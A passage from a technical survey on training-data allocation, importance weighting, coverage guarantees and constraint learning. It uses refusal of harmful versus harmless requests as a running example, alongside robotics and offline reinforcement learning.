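The calculation so far treats a wrongly refused recipe and a successful burglary as equally bad. A developer who disagrees can multiply each $\gamma_g$ by a severity weight, and the rest of the derivation stays the same. Suppose an error on a harmful request counts 100 times as much as an error on a harmless one. The best split is then 4,052 ordinary requests, 716 alarming but harmless ones, 3,924 plainly harmful ones and 1,308 disguised ones. Harmful requests make up 52% of the data instead of 10%.

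Weighting errors by severity also breaks the tie between the mirrored and uniform sets. The total error with these weights is $202\sigma^2/n$ for the mirrored set, $8.0\sigma^2/n$ for the uniform set and $5.8\sigma^2/n$ for the best split. When harm is much worse than over-refusal, uniform coverage is therefore close to the best choice and mirroring is far worse. The best split now has its highest error in the alarming but harmless region, at 14, so the extra harmful examples are likely to increase over-refusal.

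With $p=1$, the rule takes the square root of the severity weight, so a hundredfold weight increases a region's data only tenfold relative to the others. The split therefore works fairly well with rough guesses of the weight, but not with very bad ones. If the developer assumes a weight of 10 when the true weight is 100, the total error is 8.0, no better than an even split, which requires no severity estimate.

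### Experiments on five datasets

Rolf and colleagues tested their ideas on datasets that each contained two groups: photographs of animals and vehicles, skin lesions of older and younger patients, reviews of history and fantasy books, online students with more and less education, and the incomes of men and women. They used image networks, random forests and logistic regression, all small models by current standards. For each dataset they held the number of training examples constant and varied the split from all one group to all the other.

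The average error barely changed across a wide middle range of group shares. In the photographs, it rose sharply only when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the data. In the skin images, it did so only when older patients made up less than 20%. Each group's own error changed much more. A developer can therefore often protect a rare group by giving it more of the data without hurting average performance, as long as no group is almost absent.

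Rolf and colleagues fitted their formula to the results and got an exponent $p$ between 0.02 and 0.54 for each of the ten groups. These values are well below 1, so judged by average error, these data support mirroring more than the worked example does. But the allocation rule assumes the exponent is the same for every group, which it wasn't, and quite different parameter values fitted the data about equally well.

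A pilot study by Rolf and colleagues showed how much this uncertainty matters. They took 2,500 reviews from each of the two genres, fitted the formula, and used it to choose the split of a new, larger dataset that should minimize the higher of the two groups' errors. Over ten trials, the chosen splits had a lower worst-group error on average than mirroring or an even split, and no higher average error. But the splits were unstable. The recommended share for one genre ranged from 0.02% to 4% for a new dataset of 5,000 reviews, and from 0.002% to 82% for one of 40,000. Rolf and colleagues advise treating such an estimate as one signal among many. A developer with a small pilot is probably better off using the rule with a rough guess for $p$ than trusting a fitted value.

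They also found a case where extra data hurt performance. One source supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 skin images, and every lesion in it was benign. Leaving out this source improved the model's ranking of lesions from the other sources, from 0.890 to 0.905 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The formula can't represent this, because it assumes more data from any group never hurts the others.

### When does a group's share matter?

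A later study, *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025), helps explain why the results vary so much. The researchers fine-tuned models on chest X-rays, skin images and online comments, raising each group's share of the training data from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They too found power-law fits unstable and used straight lines instead. Some groups gained nothing from a larger share. The X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether they made up none or all of its training data. But the skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its training data included none from that source.

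The distance between the model's internal representations of the two groups, among examples with the same correct label, was a better predictor of which groups would benefit. Three common explanations failed to predict this: how rare the group was in the original training data, how badly the model performed on it, and how unevenly its labels were distributed. If the two groups' representations overlap, a decision rule learned from one group works on the other. Alloula and colleagues proved a version of this for models in which only the last layer changes. If the representations differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation, a distance between 0 and 1, changing the split changes a group's accuracy by at most $2\varepsilon$ plus the change in overall accuracy.

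In the allocation rule, a group that overlaps with the others has a $\sigma_g$ near zero and needs little data of its own. A developer can estimate this overlap before collecting more data. In two large X-ray models, balancing the type of image raised accuracy by two or three percentage points, while balancing gender or race did little, as the distances had predicted. In the running example, this suggests checking whether the model already represents a disguised burglary request like a plain one. If it does, a few hundred examples may be enough, but if it represents the request like any other question about a novel, disguised requests need a large share of the budget.

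### Unbalanced splits that match the balanced one

In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether training data needs to be exactly balanced even when the test data is balanced, which is the case most favourable to uniform coverage. In their main setup, every example has a correct label and one other attribute, each with two possible values, which makes four groups. A standard illustration uses photographs of land birds and waterbirds, with land or water in the background. If most waterbirds in the training data appear against water, a model may learn to classify birds by the background.

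In their theory, the label and the attribute are two noisy features, and the classifier is the linear one that is most accurate on the training distribution. Its accuracy is then calculated with all four groups counted equally. With moderately clear features, the balanced split gives an accuracy of 0.921. Pan and colleagues calculated this accuracy for 117,649 splits, and a tenth of them reached at least 0.918.

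Their formulas also show why some unbalanced splits do as well as a balanced one. With balanced data, the best classifier ignores the background. The same is true if 90% of the waterbirds and 90% of the land birds appear over water, because the background then doesn't help tell the two apart. Shares of 45%, 5%, 45% and 5% therefore also give exactly 0.921. No split can do better in this theory, because the best classifier for the balanced test ignores the background.

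Pan and colleagues' theory does not account for the number of examples. It describes errors that would remain with unlimited data, while the rule of Rolf and colleagues describes errors that shrink as data accumulate. A 5% share is harmless under Pan and colleagues' theory but could be harmful in a small dataset.

Pan and colleagues' experiments used real networks and limited data. They tested 343 splits on each of three image datasets and one dataset of toxic and harmless online comments. Many unbalanced splits again did about as well as the balanced one. On the bird images, the best splits had accuracies of 0.959 to 0.966, compared with 0.953 for the balanced split. This small advantage may be partly luck, because each split was run once and the best of 343 runs will tend to include lucky ones. When they repeated the top splits with three random seeds, the accuracies were 0.954 to 0.965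 for the birds and 0.796 to 0.807 for the comments.

They also derived which change in the shares improves accuracy fastest, and this change is often not towards balance. They tested it from three unbalanced starting points on each dataset, and in all 12 cases it raised the worst group's accuracy faster than moving towards balance did. They had picked starting points where the theory predicted a large difference, so the advantage would usually be smaller. The method also needs an estimate of how clearly the model separates each attribute, and the amount of calculation grows quickly with the number of attributes.

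This work adds a consideration that the allocation rule omits, which is how well another attribute predicts the label. Here the label is whether the model should refuse, and the other attribute is whether the wording sounds alarming. Disguised requests count as not sounding alarming. In the mirrored set, 90% of harmful requests sound alarming but only 3% of harmless ones do, so a model can score well by judging the wording. The best split for $p=1$ reduces the gap to 75% against 15%. In the uniform set both figures are 50%, so the wording no longer predicts the right reply. Other splits could give the same benefit, as long as alarming wording is equally common among harmful and harmless requests.

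### Weights in place of data

A developer who can't collect more rare cases can give the existing ones more weight. Importance weighting rests on a simple identity. If the data come from a distribution $s$ and the target distribution is $t$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\!\left[\frac{t(x)}{s(x)}\,\ell(x)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\ell(x)\right],$$

so the weighted loss on the data equals, on average, the loss on the target. It corrects the proportions, but at the price of more random error when some weights are large.

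The running example shows how much weighting can reduce precision. Suppose the developer wants to measure a model's average loss, and the loss has the same variance across requests in each of the four regions. The table shows how many examples drawn in the target proportions would give the same precision as 10,000 weighted ones.

| Dataset of 10,000 | Target: real traffic | Target: all regions equal |
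|---|---|---|
| Mirrored | 10,000 | 140 |
| Uniform | 2,710 | 10,000 |
| Best split for $p=1$ | 8,260 | 2,550 |

A mirrored set reweighted to estimate the uniform average has an effective sample size of only 140, because ten disguised requests carry a quarter of the weight. Reweighting a uniform set to match deployment loses far less precision, since no example needs a weight above 3.84. A developer who is unsure which average will matter can hedge with the best split, and collecting too many rare cases is a smaller mistake than collecting too few.

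Rolf and colleagues proved a general version of this point. Unless each group's weight is inversely proportional to the spread of its loss, a different split with different weights gives the same expected result with less variance. In their experiments, weighting helped most when a group was nearly absent, but it helped less than a better split would have. It made little difference to the random forests and worsened the predictions of book ratings. In the two image datasets, group distributionally robust optimization, which trains directly to minimize the worst group's loss, helped the individual groups more than weighting did.

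Pan and colleagues' bird data show the same weakness. One group had 28 of the 9,000 images. Bringing it up to 6,404, the same size as the other three groups, meant using each image about 229 times, and worst-group accuracy fell from 0.376 to 0.366. When the groups had unequal target sizes and this one was copied only up to 857 images, worst-group accuracy rose to 0.541.

### Weights correct a model that is too simple

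Even with plenty of data, weights are useful only if the model cannot represent the true relationship. Shimodaira (2000) showed that otherwise, maximum likelihood without weights is the best method in large samples. Tian's *Lecture 3* (2024) gives a short derivation. At every input $x$, the true parameters give the highest expected log-likelihood, so they are also best on average under any mixture of inputs.

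Byrd and Lipton point out that a misspecified model has to make errors somewhere, and that weights change where those errors fall. In the earlier example, a line is fitted to the curve $0.1x^2$, with noise of 1 and traffic between −0.1 and 0.1. An even spread of 10,000 points from −1 to 1 puts the line about 0.033 too high in the middle, for a total error of about 12 in units of $\sigma^2/n$. Weights that match the traffic remove nearly all of this bias, but they give zero weight to the nine-tenths of the points outside the traffic range, so the variance rises and the total error becomes 20. Weighting gives a lower total error only above about 17,000 points, where the bias would exceed the added variance.

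### Why the weights can fade in large networks

*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains mathematically why the weights lose their effect over long training, as Byrd and Lipton found. When a linear classifier can separate the two classes perfectly, as a large network usually can, training with the usual cross-entropy loss moves it towards the *maximum-margin* boundary, the one that stays as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Weights act like extra copies of an example, which don't move that boundary because they are in the same place as the original.

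*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) attributes the fading effect of importance weights to the shape of the loss, not the size of the network. Under cross-entropy, the loss on an example the model already classifies correctly shrinks roughly as $e^{-z}$, where $z$ is its margin. Multiplying that loss by 250 has the same effect as reducing the margin by $\ln 250\approx5.5$. Margins keep growing during training, so this fixed reduction eventually becomes negligible. If the loss shrinks as $1/z$ instead, a weight of 250 keeps its relative importance however large the margins become.

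Wang and colleagues proved that in a simple setting with one rare class and a balanced test, the maximum-margin classifier is wrong at least one time in eight. With the slower-shrinking loss and large enough weights, the error approaches zero as the dataset grows. The proof uses the cube of the usual weights, so a class ten times rarer gets a weight of about 1,000. In experiments on images, classifiers trained with their loss were up to 9% more accurate than those trained with weighted cross-entropy. Another option is to retrain only the last layer of a network, which *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies. A last layer with fewer parameters than there are examples usually can't fit them all, so the weights still matter.

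Weights also affect the order in which a network learns, even when they don't change the end result. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples of each of two digits and 10 of each of two others. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only at step 183. With weights, it learned all four together and could tell them apart by about step 70. In their theory, the imbalance causes the delay, and the network learns the common distinctions faster by a factor of roughly the square root of the imbalance ratio. Weights can therefore help when a short fine-tuning run might otherwise end before the network learns the rare cases.

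In this theory, the speeds are equal when each class is weighted in inverse proportion to the square root of its frequency, a choice that was also robust in earlier experiments. On a mirrored dataset, these weights give each region a total weight proportional to $\sqrt{\gamma_g}$, which is its share in the best split for $p=1$. In the running example, a disguised request would count 31 times as much as an ordinary one, compared with 960 times under full correction to uniform. The disguised region would have 2.5% of the total weight, as in the best split, but from ten requests instead of 247.

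## When does a learned constraint hold where there was no data?

Better splits and weights improve what a model learns about the kinds of case in its dataset. Constraint generalization means that the model also satisfies the constraint in deployment on cases unlike any in the data. Data alone can't guarantee this, because a model can be safe on every example in a dataset and still cause a disaster on a case outside it. A guarantee needs an assumption that connects the seen cases to the unseen ones. One possible assumption is that nearby cases are about equally safe. The data then only has to leave no large gaps, which favours uniform coverage. Another is that future cases come from the same distribution as the data. A large sample is then enough, whatever gaps it leaves, which favours mirroring deployment.

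### Guarantees from distance

Suppose a function $h(x)$ measures how safe each case $x$ is, with negative values for unsafe cases. Suppose also that every point of a region lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of some sample, that $h$ is at least $m$ at every sample, and that $h$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Any point $x$ in the region then has a sample $x_i$ close by, and

$$h(x)\ \ge\ h(x_i)-L\,|x-x_i|\ \ge\ m-L\epsilon .$$

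So the whole region is safe if $L\epsilon\le m$. For a robot vacuum cleaner, $h$ could be the distance to the nearest wall. Moving one centimetre changes that distance by at most one centimetre, so $L=1$. If the robot has ten centimetres of clearance at every measured spot, and no part of its path is more than ten centimetres from a measured spot, it can't hit a wall.

The guarantee depends only on the largest gap between samples, not on how often the robot visits each place. A mirrored dataset usually has its largest gaps among the rare cases. Closing every gap takes many more samples as the number of dimensions grows. A grid with ten points per axis has 100 points in two dimensions and ten billion in ten. Halving $\epsilon$ in ten dimensions multiplies the number of points by 1,024.

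Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, used this argument to learn a safety function from records of experts. A *control barrier function* is a safety function for which every state has some available action that keeps $h$ from falling too fast as it nears zero. A system that always takes such an action never leaves the region where $h$ is positive. The experts supply pairs of states and actions, and the region to certify consists of all states within $\epsilon$ of an expert's state. Robey and colleagues surround this region with a thin layer of points that they label unsafe, which a computer can generate on a grid or at random without an expert. The learned function must be above a positive margin at the experts' states, be below a negative margin in the layer, and satisfy the condition on actions with some margin. For each requirement,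 Robey and colleagues check that the gap between samples times the steepness of the function is no larger than the margin.

The margins are hard to satisfy together, because a function that drops from a positive to a negative value over a short distance is steep, which raises $L$. Robey and colleagues therefore exempt the expert states closest to the layer from the positive margin. In a test with two variables, every point of the region was within 0.017 of an expert state and the positive margin was 0.1, so the function could change by at most 6 per unit of distance. They verified that all the conditions held. The expert data covered a ring, and the region that the learned function marked as safe had about half the ring's area. The method had also labelled points in the middle of the ring as unsafe, although they were safe. An extension of the method drops such labels where the system can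 leave an area only by passing through the certified region.

In a second test, Robey and colleagues trained a neural network to keep two simulated aircraft apart, using flights from 400 random starting points. The system has six variables, so a grid with ten points per axis would have needed a million points. The learned function steered the aircraft away from each other from every head-on start they tried, but Robey and colleagues report a full check of the conditions only for the two-variable system, so the evidence here is limited to the flights. They advise that demonstrations show how to move away from danger, which records of uneventful driving rarely do. They also hope that later work will need fewer samples by guaranteeing safety for "typical" behaviour instead of covering the space uniformly. *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (Lindemann,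 Robey and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to allow for errors in the system model and sensors, and tests it on camera images from a driving simulator, but its guarantee still depends on the density of the data.

This guarantee is of little use for language if distance is measured by wording. Changing one word can make a request harmful, so $L$ is very large.

### Guarantees from frequency

The second kind of guarantee comes from independent tests. A model that violates its constraint at a rate $p$ passes all $n$ tests with probability $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-np}$, which is 5% at $p=3/n$. So if the model passes every test, its violation rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. This bound doesn't require a distance or $L$, and it doesn't depend on the number of variables.

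Testing 3,000 cases without finding a violation gives an upper limit of 0.1% on the violation rate. For a system with a million uses a day, that allows about 1,000 violations a day, and lowering the limit to one a day would take three million cases without a violation. The running example has 1,000 disguised harmful requests a day, so a model that complied with all of them would pass a 3,000-request test that mirrors deployment about one time in twenty.

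The tests must also be independent of each other and of the training. Variations on a few templates are not independent of each other. Success on all of a model's own training cases provides no such guarantee, because training selected the model for handling them.

The *scenario approach*, a method from control engineering, accounts for that selection, so that the same cases can serve for both design and certification. Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain Convex Programs*, considered an engineer who wants the cheapest design that works in every possible situation. There may be infinitely many situations, so the engineer draws $N$ of them at random and finds the cheapest design that works in those. They showed that this design fails in only a small portion of all situations if $N$ is large enough. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*,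 give a simple sufficient number:

$$N\ \ge\ \frac{2}{\epsilon}\left(\ln\frac1\beta+d\right).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest acceptable share of failures, $\beta$ is the probability that the guarantee is wrong, and $d$ is the number of adjustable quantities in the design. The problem must be convex, which means that any blend of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. One example is a controller designed to cancel noise in a system with uncertain properties. With three adjustable quantities, $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\beta=10^{-10}$, the design required 5,206 random situations. Making $\beta$ much smaller requires relatively few extra situations because $\beta$ appears only inside a logarithm.

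Campi and Garatti (2008) proved a sharper bound that is exact for one class of problems, so no general bound can improve on it. With one adjustable quantity, it reduces to $(1-\epsilon)^N\le\beta$, the calculation behind the $3/n$ rule. For 3,000 clean cases, the limit is 0.1% with one adjustable quantity, 0.21% with three, and about 35% with 1,000. With as many adjustable quantities as cases, there is effectively no guarantee. A neural network usually has far more parameters than training examples, and its training problem also isn't convex.

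Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) extended the approach to problems that are not convex. They replaced $d$ with the size of a small subset of the cases that would have produced the same design, which the engineer finds afterwards. *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties* (Carè, Campi and Garatti, 2026) shows that the same data can also certify a property the engineer didn't design for, such as stability with a margin when the engineer asked only for stability. But the theory requires that adding a case the design already handles leaves the design unchanged. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't meet this condition, since even a correctly answered example shifts the weights a little. Developers of language models therefore still need a separate test set.

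*Scen-Opt* (2026), a software toolbox for these methods, emphasizes that scenario guarantees hold without any knowledge of the distribution. However, they apply only to the distribution that supplied the cases. According to Campi and colleagues, the probabilities can represent either how often situations occur or how important the designer considers them. In the noise example, they drew the uncertain properties uniformly from a square, so the 1% is a share of that square, not of the systems in use. Uniform data can also support a probabilistic guarantee, but only about the uniform average.

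### Moving a guarantee to other traffic

A guarantee for one distribution also limits the error on another if the two are not too different. Let $s_i$ be region $i$'s share of the data, $t_i$ its share of the target traffic and $e_i$ the model's error rate there. Then

$$\sum_i t_i e_i=\sum_i \frac{t_i}{s_i}\,s_i e_i\ \le\ \left(\max_i \frac{t_i}{s_i}\right)\sum_i s_i e_i .$$

The error on the target is at most the error on the data times the largest *density ratio* $t_i/s_i$. The equality on the left is the importance-weighting identity, which *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) also uses to relate the two errors. For the four regions of requests, the largest ratios are:

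| Dataset | Target: real traffic | Target: all regions equal | Target: any mixture of the regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrored | 1 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Uniform | 3.84 | 1 | 4 |
| Best split for $p=1$ | 1.25 | 10 | 40 |

If the data are spread uniformly over $K$ regions, the error under any mixture of those regions is at most $K$ times the error on the data. Any other split has a larger factor, because it gives some region less than $1/K$ of the data, and future traffic could come entirely from that region. This seems to be the clearest theoretical argument for uniform coverage when future traffic is unknown. A model that is wrong on every disguised request and right on everything else reaches the factor of 250 for mirrored data, with an error of 0.1% on the mirrored set and 25% on the uniform one.

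The relevant ratio can be much smaller for a particular kind of error. Suppose a model complies with no harmful request in a uniform test of 3,000 cases, so its violation rate on that mix is below 0.1%. Only the two harmful regions can produce violations, and the larger of their ratios of traffic share to test share is 0.009/0.25 = 0.036. The violation rate in real traffic is therefore below 0.0036%, or 36 violations a day at a million uses a day, compared with 1,000 after a clean mirrored test of the same size. The mirrored test is better for wrongful refusals, where the upper limit is 1,000 a day after a clean mirrored test and 3,840 after a clean uniform one.

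These calculations assume that only the regions' shares change. If users invent a new disguise, the ratio for those requests is infinite and the bound is useless. Finer regions would capture more such changes, but they raise $K$. A grid of ten billion regions would give a factor of ten billion. When there are no clear regions, the developer has to estimate the ratio from data. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) cites earlier findings that corrections that use estimated ratios can be fragile and have high variance even when the shift seems minor.

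### Why safe examples leave the boundary open

So far, someone has been able to say whether each case is safe, but sometimes nobody can write the constraint down and the only evidence is the behaviour of experts who obey it. The safe gap between cars merging onto a motorway, for example, depends on speed, traffic and weather. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reviews methods for inferring such constraints. A typical method starts with no constraint and finds the policy with the highest reward. If that policy does something the experts never do, such as crossing a particular square on a grid, the method forbids it and finds the best policy again. It repeats this until the policy reproduces the experts' behaviour.

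Safe examples alone can't determine the constraint. If every recorded driver on a street stays at or below 50 km/h, the limit could be 50 or 80, or there might be no limit. One record of unsafe driving at 60 narrows the limit to between 50 and 60. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* that the data can't distinguish two constraints that differ only in places the expert never visits. Many methods forbid everything the expert didn't do, which is safe but can make a new task impossible.

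Unsafe examples supply the missing side, but they may be dangerous to collect when an example is a car crash. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, infer them from safe demonstrations instead. If a careful driver who wants to save time takes a nine-minute detour when a six-minute route exists, something on the six-minute route must be forbidden. Their method samples many such faster routes and divides the space into cells. Every cell on a demonstrated route must be safe, and every faster route must contain at least one unsafe cell. If a faster route crosses cells A, B and C, and other demonstrations pass through A and C, then B must be unsafe. The method marks a cell as unsafe only when the data rule out every alternative, so the cells it marks are guaranteed to be unsafe, but it may miss others. Robey and colleagues' method makes the opposite error,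 because it guarantees that the region it allows is safe but forbids some safe states.

The inference assumes that the driver's goal is known and that the driver pursues it well. If the driver took the detour for the scenery, the method would infer a hazard that doesn't exist. Chou and colleagues allow for some inefficiency. If a driver may be up to 20% slower than the best safe route, we can infer from a nine-minute drive only that routes under 7.5 minutes are unsafe. Their method also needs an even sample of all more efficient trajectories, which Kim and colleagues consider difficult to get in problems with many variables. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025), a system that turns language instructions into robot control, still uses this idea. It simulates random actions and treats the trajectories that are more efficient than the expert's as unsafe.

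Unsafe examples are easier to obtain for language models, because a toxic reply in a training file harms no one. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) proposes a training objective that makes good demonstrations more likely and bad ones less likely under a combined model of reward and cost. The bad demonstrations include replies that reveal private information, and the paper describes such examples as key to discovering the constraint.

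### Aiming for the boundary

Cases close to the boundary locate it best, as with the two clusters of training points in the harmfulness example. If there is one boundary between −1 and 1 and every label is correct, ten evenly spaced examples locate it to within a gap of 0.18. If each new example instead goes in the middle of the gap that still contains the boundary, ten examples narrow that gap to 0.002. Most of these examples are close to one point that real cases may seldom reach, so the resulting dataset is neither uniform nor representative.

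*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) applies this principle without any unsafe examples. A demonstration through open space shows only that the space is safe. But if the shortest path bends tightly around an obstacle, the point of contact lies on the boundary, and the bend shows which way the boundary faces. The method keeps a statistical model of the unknown constraint and finds the place where the boundary is least certain. It then picks a start and finish for the next demonstration that are likely to force the path against the boundary there. In simulations of a wheeled vehicle and a quadcopter, and on a real robot arm with seven joints, this produced more accurate constraints than random starts and finishes.

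Covering the boundary still takes many examples when the space has many dimensions. The boundary of a ten-dimensional region has nine dimensions, so covering it with ten points per axis takes about a billion points, compared with ten billion for the whole space. Dataset designers therefore still need to know which parts of the boundary matter, and deployment data can help by showing where real cases approach it. Boundary examples are also hard to label consistently, because annotators are most likely to disagree on borderline cases.

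### Do learned constraints carry over to new tasks?

Kim and colleagues proved two results about learning a constraint from several tasks. The first is that identifying the constraint everywhere requires as many independent expert policies as there are combinations of state and action, which is 400 for a grid of 100 squares with four possible moves. Each expert must also have given up some reward because of the constraint, since an expert the constraint never obstructs provides no information about where it lies. The second result concerns a weaker goal, good average performance on new tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks. The number of training tasks this requires grows with the square of the episode length, but only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints.

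They tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze whose walls it could pass through for a penalty. Given demonstrations of only one task, the method learned false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and combining them also failed. Training a single constraint on all ten tasks together approximately recovered the maze, and the resulting policies matched the experts in both reward and violations. They measured those policies on the same ten tasks, so the experiment is more direct evidence that varied demonstrations help than that the method succeeds on a new task.

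In later work, the number of demonstrations mattered too. The method in *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) infers the physical limits of an unfamiliar robot partner from records of earlier cooperation. In a setting with two mobile robot arms, it got 19% of the constraint description wrong after one demonstration and 0.9% after eight.

Some methods are designed to be cautious where data is missing. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) lowers the estimated value of any state unlike those in the demonstrations. On four simulated tasks, its method violated the constraints less than two methods that infer the constraint explicitly, but it gave up some reward on tasks that involved a lot of interaction. The method can still be too cautious or not cautious enough where demonstrations are sparse.

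*ILCL* (2025) learns constraints on the order and timing of events. It transferred a learned constraint to a real robot inserting a peg into holes with slopes that were not in the demonstrations, and the examples shown look successful. In its comparisons, earlier methods, including Kim and colleagues', sometimes earned high rewards only by violating the constraint often, even in environments they had been trained on. The success in the maze may therefore not extend to constraints that depend on the order of events.

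A learned constraint can also depend on how quickly the demonstrator can stop or turn. A loaded lorry at full speed ten metres from a wall is certain to crash. A careful driver avoids that state as well as the crash itself, so safe demonstrations can't show which of the two the constraint forbids. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, proved that under ideal conditions, methods that learn constraints from demonstrations recover every state from which failure is inevitable, not just the failures themselves. They confirmed this approximately in simulation, using about 200 demonstrations of robots steering around a circular obstacle. The constraint learned from a sluggish robot covered a larger area than the one learned from an agile robot, although the obstacle was the same.

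According to Qadri and colleagues' analysis, a constraint learned from a very agile robot still works for a sluggish one if the sluggish robot plans far enough ahead. A constraint learned from the sluggish robot, however, makes the agile one avoid places it could cross safely. They suggest collecting demonstrations from systems that move in different ways, learning a constraint from each, and forbidding only the states that all the constraints forbid.

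## What must a fixed dataset contain for a safe policy to be learned from it?

The methods above had to infer a constraint from what experts avoided. In offline reinforcement learning, the dataset usually includes the cost of every step, so the learner knows how harmful each recorded drive was. But it can't find out what would have happened if the driver had acted differently, so the dataset has to contain the actions a good and safe policy would take. Whether it needs much more depends on how the learner treats gaps in the data and how many cost thresholds the policy has to work under.

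### Why missing actions are dangerous

Many offline methods estimate the *value* of each action, which is the total reward a policy is expected to earn after taking it in a given situation. They calculate this by adding the action's immediate reward to the estimated value of the best action that could follow. Recorded results keep the estimates accurate for actions in the data, but a neural network has to extrapolate for all other actions.

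A learner that chooses the action with the highest estimated value tends to choose one whose estimate is too high. Suppose drivers at a crossing always braked, which is worth 60, and nobody tried any of ten other actions, each worth 50. If the estimates for the ten have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10, at least one of them exceeds 60 about 82% of the time. The learner then chooses an action that is worse than braking. It also uses the inflated value to evaluate earlier steps, so the error spreads backwards through the drive.

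Cost estimates have the same problem, and a limit on cost makes it worse. Liu and colleagues point out that small errors in estimated value rarely matter much in ordinary offline learning. Under a cost limit, however, slightly underestimating the cost can remove the penalty for unsafe behaviour, and overestimating it can make the policy useless. One method they tested, constraints penalized Q-learning, failed in both ways. Its cost was 12.5 times the limit on a task where a simulated car presses buttons, while on nine driving tasks its cost was far below the limit but it earned almost no reward.

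### Coverage of every policy or of one good policy

Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, sets out two standards for the data. Let $d^{\pi}_h(s,a)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ is in situation $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$, and let $\mu_h(s,a)$ be the probability of the same pair in the data. *All-policy coverage* means that there is a finite number $C$ such that

$$\frac{d^{\pi}_h(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)}\le C$$

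for every policy, step, situation and action. *Single-policy coverage* requires this for only one policy, normally the best one, and $C^*$ is the smallest number that works for it. Both are limits on a density ratio, with a policy's own behaviour as the target.

All-policy coverage can require far more data than single-policy coverage. A warehouse robot with 10,000 squares and four possible moves has 40,000 square-move pairs. Data spread evenly over these pairs satisfy all-policy coverage, but $C$ is 40,000 if some policy is certain to make a particular move from a particular square at a given step. Under single-policy coverage, a log of the best policy has $C^*=1$, and a log in which one run in ten follows the best policy has a $C^*$ of at most 10, whatever happens in the other nine.

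A less demanding standard, from experimental design, is to choose data whose information matrix is large in every direction, which Che calls feature coverage. This is enough for supervised learning if the model has the right form, but not for offline reinforcement learning, where errors can compound as the learner works backwards, even if a linear model can represent the values of every policy exactly. For such a model, all-policy coverage is enough only when the data consist of complete trajectories instead of isolated steps. This is a reason to record whole drives, even if a collection of separate moments could cover the road more evenly.

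### How pessimism uses the weaker condition

A pessimistic learner lowers its estimate for any policy that would enter thinly covered parts of the data. Suppose that it calculates a score $L(\pi)$ for each policy that is, with high probability, no higher than the true value $V(\pi)$ and at most $2u(\pi)$ below it. The uncertainty $u(\pi)$ is large if the policy takes actions with little data. The learner then picks the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest score. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy,

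$$V(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ L(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ L(\pi^*)\ \ge\ V(\pi^*)-2u(\pi^*).$$

The loss depends only on the uncertainty about the best policy, because a lack of data about other policies can lower their scores but not raise them. In the crossing example, the ten untried actions would lose most of their estimated value, so the learner would brake.

*Pessimistic Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that this works without data on every situation and action. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) gives a bound on the loss that grows as

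$$\sqrt{\frac{H^3\,S\,C^*}{n}},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors, where $H$ is the number of steps, $S$ the number of possible situations and $n$ the number of trajectories. The data needed for a given guarantee are therefore proportional to $C^*$, and the warehouse robot would need 4,000 times as many runs at 40,000 as at 10. If the best policy takes an action that is absent from the data, $C^*$ is infinite. In that case, according to Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, no method can reliably improve the policy without further assumptions.

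With a constraint, the learner should also be pessimistic about cost, assuming that poorly documented actions cost more than they seem to. But the best policy's cost is usually right at the threshold, so any overestimate of cost rules it out. In the driving example from the start, the best policy for a threshold of 10 drives carefully 77% of the time and speeds 23% of the time, for an average reward of 75.8. If the learner overestimates both costs by 2, it will speed only 15% of the time and earn 73.8. The learner can instead accept small violations of the threshold. *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that its method finds a nearly optimal policy that approximately meets the cost limits, using an amount of data that grows with the coverage ratio.

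### One threshold or the whole frontier

An operator may want to change the cost threshold after training, for example to make a delivery robot more cautious near a school. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) frames this as finding one policy that takes the threshold as an input and is optimal for every threshold in a range. The data must then cover the best policy at each threshold. Plotted by cost and reward, these policies form the *frontier*, the highest reward attainable at each level of cost.

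The table uses the four drives to show how the requirement changes. It compares a log that is 99% careful driving and 1% speeding with a dataset that has equal numbers of all four drives, assuming that the drives have no steps in common.

| Threshold | Best policy | Average reward | $C^*$, careful log | $C^*$, even dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Half parked, half careful | 35 | Infinite | 2 |
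| 4 | All careful | 70 | 1.01 | 4 |
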